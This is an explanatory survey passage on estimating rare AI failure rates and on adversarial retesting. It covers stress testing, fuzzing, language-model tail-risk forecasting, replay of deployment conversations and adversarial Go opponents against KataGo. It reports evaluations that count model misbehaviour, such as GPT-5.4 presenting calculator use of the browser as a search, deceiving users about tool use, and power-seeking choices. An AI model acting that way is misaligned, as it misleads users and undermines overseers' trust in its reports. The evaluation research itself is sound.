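Suppose a second kind of input occurs once in 1,000 uses and the system fails on 10% of these inputs. This adds 10 failures per 100,000 uses, so the true rate is 13 in 100,000, more than four times the estimate. The 50 ordinary trials have only a 5% chance of including even one such input and a 0.5% chance of including one that fails. If one does fail, the estimate becomes far too high, because an ordinary trial has a weight of about 2 and a single failure adds two percentage points.

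The formula is still correct on average, but a tester who runs the experiment once will probably get an answer that is far too low. If the test never includes the second kind of input, even the average is wrong. By the 3/n rule, 50 ordinary trials without a failure only show that the failure rate on ordinary inputs is below about 6%, which is 2,000 times the estimate. The estimate of 3 in 100,000 is therefore only as reliable as the tester's reasons for believing that the system rarely fails elsewhere.

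### Learning where an agent fails

Testers often don't know in advance which inputs are risky. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict which inputs were risky for two simulated agents. One drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if the body fell over.

The typical finished humanoid fell only once in 110,000 attempts. Because the finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, the researchers trained the predictor on failures from earlier in each agent's training, when the agent was less reliable. To find a failure, they generated many random starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.

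To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling and tested each starting condition in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its predicted risk. A condition with a 1% predicted risk therefore got ten times as many tests, relative to its frequency, as one with a 0.01% risk. This gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are right.

| Number of attempts needed | Driving | Humanoid |
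|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians for five agents. The last two give the attempts needed for a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true failure rate, which the researchers had measured separately with millions of attempts. The predictor made finding a failure about 200 times faster for driving and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid, but estimating the rate only 14 and 34 times faster. Estimation sped up less because it requires tests on every important kind of bad starting condition, while finding a failure takes only one such condition.

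The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the predictor may assign a low risk to the starting conditions that trigger it, and the estimated failure rate will then usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting conditions from which the agent had failed during training. One finished humanoid agent no longer failed from any of these, but it still fell from others. They suggest running random tests alongside the predictor, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

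### The most likely way to fail

Some failures develop over many steps, such as two aircraft turning towards each other while their instruments give slightly wrong readings. A tester with a simulator can nearly always force a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the test car's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

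The search program controls the random disturbances in the simulator, such as wind, sensor errors and other people's actions. It receives a reward for causing a failure and loses points for using improbable disturbances. It adds the logarithms of the probabilities at each step, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Three independent disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001, so a failure that needs only two of them scores higher. Over many simulations, the program learns which disturbances lead to likely failures.

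Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, didn't. This comparison, a form of differential testing, shows where a replacement might make matters worse. They reported the results to the ACAS X team during development.

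The overall failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If the most likely sequence of events leading to failure has a probability of one in a million, but 500 others each have a probability of one in 10 million, the others together are 50 times as likely. Aviation researchers therefore also use importance sampling, which means they simulate a disproportionate number of dangerous encounters and weight the results to correct for this. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that neither importance sampling nor searching for the most likely failure guarantees safety, because both can miss scenarios. Both also depend on how well the simulator reproduces real pilots, sensors and weather.

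### Will the next fuzzing input reveal anything new?

If a fuzzer runs for a week without finding a crash, its operator has to decide whether to continue. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. Each fuzzing input is like a caught animal, and its path through the program is its species. If many paths have appeared only once, there are probably many more to find.

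The estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is simple:

chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ paths seen exactly once / inputs tried

We can see why by removing one input at random from those already tried. The chance that none of the remaining inputs took its path equals the share of tried inputs that took a path no other input took. The next input should have nearly the same chance of taking a new path.

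Böhme fuzzed an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 1 in 140,000. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million. A new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the chance of finding one is no higher than this. But these probabilities apply to the fuzzer's inputs, and users' image files may be very different.

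The calculation also assumes that the chance of reaching each path stays constant. This is not true of a coverage-guided fuzzer, which mutates its most recent discoveries and so becomes more likely to find whatever lies near them. Böhme and Liyanage found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that risk estimates designed for purely random fuzzing were substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop when reaching the desired level of risk would take a run orders of magnitude longer.

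The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) found that a tester who waited for the estimate to fall below a chosen limit would test for seven times longer than with their own estimator, whose median error was a fifth as large. Their estimator accounts for discoveries that aren't independent. For example, one unusual input may execute several new parts of the program, and counting each part separately would exaggerate how much remains undiscovered.

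### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a rare failure may depend on an unusual prompt, an unlikely answer or both. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model produces an unwanted answer. They use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered version of the model that produces unwanted ones more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

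Both models can calculate these probabilities, so the tester doesn't have to guess how often an answer normally occurs. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. However, rewording a prompt sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one prompt is a poor guide to the failure rate in use.

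Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then look at how this probability rises among the most dangerous prompts. According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of records and other extremes, the rise often follows a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability exceeded by one prompt in n, the researchers assume that:

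−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

They work out C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the small set. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of e⁻¹⁶, about 1 in 9 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a failure probability of e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and e⁻², or 13.5%, for the riskiest in 100,000. A small test with no visible failures can thus give warning that a few prompts in a large deployment will fail often.

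Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When the prompts requested dangerous information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts, was off by a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

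In another experiment, Claude answered multiple-choice questions after receiving different background instructions. The researchers forecast the highest probability of an undesirable choice, such as seeking power. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when the small set contained no case above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The small and large sets also came from the same source, whereas users may start asking for different things after a release.

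Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. Suppose 10% of random prompts produce answers longer than 1,000 words. The tester generates new prompts that also pass this limit and finds that 10% of them produce more than 3,000 words. If 20% of the prompts that pass 3,000 words also pass 8,000, the probability that a random prompt produces more than 8,000 words is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%.

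Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate and tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method needs a graded measure, such as length, so that the tester can recognise answers that are closer to failure. Uesato and colleagues couldn't use it for their humanoid, which either fell or didn't. Eshra and colleagues made their prompts with a fixed procedure that converted random numbers into strings of words and word fragments, and their estimates changed substantially when they changed that procedure. They say that their results aren't failure rates in use.

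An estimate of zero is particularly misleading. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce a particular word or word fragment, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that lead to this output often found none and returned zero. An older method that uses the model's internal signals avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's new method was generally more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally, but the older one did better when underestimates counted much more than overestimates. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may therefore reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

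### Questions that a model gets right half the time

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method for finding test items that a model passes about half the time. These items provide the most information about the model's ability. One attempt at an item with pass probability p provides information proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. One attempt at an item the model passes half the time thus provides about as much information as 25 attempts at an item it passes 99% of the time.

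Wang and colleagues use a simpler version of the item response formula from the audits of answer keys, with only an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each item:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Nine reference models each attempted every item 40 times to measure its difficulty, and the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time were kept. The items cover four skills, including following precise instructions and resisting pressure to agree with a user's mistake. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the existing items, a search program makes new ones by adding complications to simple requests. It gives each item a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the model's pass rate, so the reward is highest when the model passes half the time. A search for failures would instead reward items that the model never passes.

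The search worked fairly well on the nine reference models, and stronger models generally received harder items. Wang and colleagues then tested five new models with a short selection of items and compared the resulting ability estimates with those from the full set. For models within the range of the reference group, the two estimates differed by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 units, depending on the skill, or 3 to 6 percentage points on an item the model has an even chance of getting right.

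The short test was less accurate outside that range. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, it estimated the ability to resist pressure at 1.78, compared with 3.13 from the full set. On an item of difficulty zero, these estimates imply failure rates of 14% and 4%. Adding 50 new items brought the two estimates closer together, to 2.35 and 2.96.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation can place models on a common scale, but its failure rates don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because its test items are chosen so that each model fails about half of them. A tester could try to estimate the rate in ordinary use by measuring the difficulty of a random sample of users' requests and applying the scale's formula. But most of those requests would be easy for a good model, so the formula would have to hold far from the 50% point where the test items are concentrated. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000, for example,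 means that the model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 9.2 units. Occasional lapses on easy questions, like those in Humanity's First Exam, could make the true failure rate much higher than the formula predicts.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to earlier users' conversations can estimate a new model's failure rate more directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write another. A grading model then counts how often the new answers contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers measure the same rates in real use and compare them with the predictions.

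They mainly compared the random sample with real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, a form of adversarial selection. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half from one model to the next. Where both methods were available, the random sample correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts, which is barely better than chance. This is direct evidence that prompts chosen for past failures can be a poor guide to failure rates in use.

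The predicted rates were usually close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. It did better than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially.

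The method's worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

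People outside OpenAI can't access these conversations, but they can use public collections. With WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The private sample excludes business customers, users who don't allow their data to be used for model improvement, and conversations with attached files, so the predictions may not hold for them.

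Random replay also tends to miss rare failures, as any random test does. OpenAI considers it unsuitable for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the selection, which is importance sampling again. The weights would be based on how common each kind of conversation is in the company's logs, which is better than a tester's guess. But the logs don't include things that users will start trying only when a new model makes them possible.

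## Does fixing the failures found make a system reliable?

How much it helps to fix a failure found in testing depends largely on whether developers can correct a rule in the program or can only train it on more examples.

### Correcting a rule and retraining a network

In ordinary code, one correction can remove a whole class of failures. LLVM's mistake with −3, for example, came from a safety check that treated signed numbers as unsigned. Changing the check to a signed comparison fixes it for −3 and for every other constant, including the billions nobody has tested. Another developer can confirm this by reading the corrected line.

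Such repairs can be incomplete. Wolfram's first fix to Mathematica's determinant calculations left a fault, but that fault was also in a specific piece of code, and the developers eventually found it.

The neural integrator that failed on 17 cos(83x) has no line of code for dividing one coefficient by another, so its developers can't fix the error by correcting that line. They could retrain it on problems it got wrong, together with the correct answers, which would adjust millions of numbers at once. It would then score well on the old failures whether it had learned the general rule or only those problems and others very like them.

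### An opponent that beats KataGo

Research on the board game Go shows this difficulty. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win.

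Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. The second program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first weakness the opponent found in the Go program KataGo concerned passing. A game ends when both players pass, and the opponent tricked KataGo into passing while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then fixed this with ordinary code, adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result. The opponent lost all of the next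 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new opponent lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

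### Why strong players hadn't exposed it

The opponent plays Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. Its odd strategy works only against a player that misjudges rings, so a strong human has no reason to try it. KataGo had also rarely faced such positions in training, because it played against a copy of itself that gained nothing by creating them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

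People can learn to use the trick. A Go expert on the research team studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). Matches against the strongest players test how well KataGo handles the positions that strong play produces, so they are a poor way to look for mistakes in other positions.

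### Three defences and new opponents

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began retraining it against the ring attack in December 2022. About 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of 1%, started from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against this version. The retrained opponent won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now examined 4,096 positions per move.

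Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the second, they trained KataGo and an opponent in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each new attack before the opponent looked for another. In the third, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo's network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that it might therefore have learned a local rule that fails for large groups.

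They tested each defence with newly trained opponents. The table also includes the May 2023 result.

| Defence | New opponent's method | Positions examined per move by the defender | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
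| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| New kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. Its play relies on capturing one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the December ring attack to KataGo's training. Three months later, another opponent could still beat the latest version with a larger ring.

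The defences did help. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the opponents it had trained on, and the long-ring attack almost stopped working when KataGo searched more. But the new opponents often took little computing power to train. The long-ring opponent needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

People see the different rings as nearly the same problem, and a beginner can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo trained on many examples and learned to handle the shapes it had practised, but not rings in general. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that KataGo's type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play training, in which a program plays only against a copy of itself.

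The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says that defending against any fixed attack is quick and easy. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. Finding those attacks is the bottleneck, since the attacks in the nine-round experiment used 18 times as much computing power as the defences.

There is little evidence about newer versions of KataGo. Ke Jie, a former world champion, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing as if they were stupid, even when the program starts with a nine-stone handicap, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark fits the earlier results, but it wasn't a test.

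A similar pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. An attacking program could make it fail 91.2% of the time. Retraining cut this to 16.2% and nearly eliminated failures at the main weak point, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

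### Training language models on their failures

In Go, the researchers tested whether any opponent trained with little compute could still win. Most studies of language models use a less demanding standard, checking whether training on failures reduces the number of errors on other tests.

One round of training on questions written to fool a model can hurt performance on other kinds of questions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people either to write questions that would fool a model or to write questions with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better than models trained on the ordinary ones on other adversarial test sets, but worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources.

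The biases that distort adversarial benchmarks may explain this. Adversarial questions focus too much on one model's weaknesses and too little on what other tests cover, and a model trained on them also learns any mistakes in the answers.

More rounds of finding and fixing failures seem to help. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2022) collected examples that test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, as Adversarial NLI did, but over 20 rounds instead of three. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on examples written without a model to fool. The examples were also more varied in wording and grammar. But they covered only a small set of texts, so the benefit may not extend to others.

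This doesn't contradict the results in Go, where nine rounds still left KataGo open to attack. A model's failure rate on a fixed set of questions can fall a great deal even if an opponent trained to find any remaining weakness succeeds almost as often as before.

Developers can also choose which failures to train on. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write examples for the same statement task. They keep an example only if the model being trained gets it wrong and three judge models all agree with the intended answer. A program sorts these failures into groups, such as errors with negation or numbers, and another program decides which groups to use for training. After each round of retraining, the second program receives a reward for improvement on a validation set and penalties for any loss of ordinary accuracy and for using more data.

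This method raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-base, a small 2019 language model, from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on Adversarial NLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI gain is probably due partly to a weak starting point, because RoBERTa-base normally scores about 87% after ordinary training on that dataset. The gains on SNLI and MultiNLI are still useful evidence, because people wrote those test questions without trying to fool a model.

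Stronger tests can also help by correcting the reward a model receives during training. For *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 64 attempts at each of about 22,000 programming problems and had a model write tests aimed at the remaining mistakes in those attempts. Over three rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from 11 to 35, and the share of attempts that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. Training Qwen3-4B with these tests raised its average score on four other benchmarks by 4.2 points.

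Some of that gain would probably have come from training with any reasonable tests. The result is consistent with the small gain in CodeHacker's training experiment. Ruan and colleagues also found that more rounds of strengthening gave better results. They removed tests that fewer than 10% of the attempts passed, because such tests were probably wrong. This avoids penalizing correct attempts, but it may also discard the tests that expose the most common mistakes.

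### What happens after publication

After testers publish a set of failures, copies and discussions of the questions may enter a model's training data by accident, or developers may deliberately train it on similar questions. Even if neither happens, developers may choose the version of the model that scores best. Scores rise in all these cases, and they also rise if models have become more capable.

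SimpleBench shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, designed to be easy for people and hard for models. An early version of its website listed scores of 83.7% for people and 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 76.4%, and Claude Fable has scored 81.9%.

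The makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every tested model, which suggests that at least one model has caught up. The human baseline is imprecise because it comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. A score of about 82% on 200 questions also has a margin of error of about five points, so the difference between Claude Fable and the human baseline is too small to show which is better.

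SimpleBench has a separate public set of questions, and developers can learn a benchmark's style from a few examples. A model might learn to look for a trick whenever a question seems too easy, which would raise its SimpleBench score but could lead it to misread straightforward questions. A tester could check for this by pairing each trick question with a nearly identical one that has no trick. A model with better common sense should do well on both, while one that has only learned to look for tricks should do worse on the plain versions.

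### Retesting after a repair

A tester who suspects that a model has memorised published answers can generate new versions of the questions. ASyMOB's numeric variants, for example, can be replaced with new random ones. If the model does much worse on new versions of equal difficulty, it probably learned the old answers instead of the method. But generated questions vary only in the ways their author thought of. In Go, the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it strongly affected KataGo's play. A person writing variants could easily have left these unchanged, because they make little difference to a human player.

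The tester can also hide some of the failures from the developers. Suppose a search finds 400 failures, and the tester gives the developers a random half. On a second attempt, the old version of the model solves 30% of each half. After retraining, the new version solves 95% of the released half and 60% of the hidden half. The 30-point gain on the hidden half shows that the training helped with similar failures, and the other 35 points on the released half probably come from learning those particular questions. With 200 hidden questions, the 60% has a margin of error of about seven points. All variants of a seed must go into the same half, or the developers will in effect see the hidden questions.

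A hidden set becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between versions. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 60% and make independent mistakes, the best will score about 66% on the 200 questions by luck. The hidden half also comes from the same search as the released half, so it can't reveal kinds of failure that the search missed.

To find out whether the fixes made the system reliable, the tester needs to run a new search on the repaired system. Suppose 20% of the questions in the original search made the model fail, and 18% do in a new search with the same budget and method. The model may have improved on the failures found earlier, but it still has many others. Winterer and colleagues used a simpler version of this check on logic solvers when they reran the remaining failing formulas after each repair. For a neural network, rerunning old failures isn't enough,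 because retraining can also create new weaknesses.

A new search that finds a failure proves that the repair was incomplete, but one that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the search may have been too weak. The ninth-round opponent won 42% of its games against the nine-round version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The long-ring opponent won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so a tester who had tried only that opponent might have concluded that extra search made KataGo nearly safe. Several opponents from earlier rounds also did badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, because they had got stuck during training. The ninth-round opponent beat those versions too, which showed that they still had the weakness.
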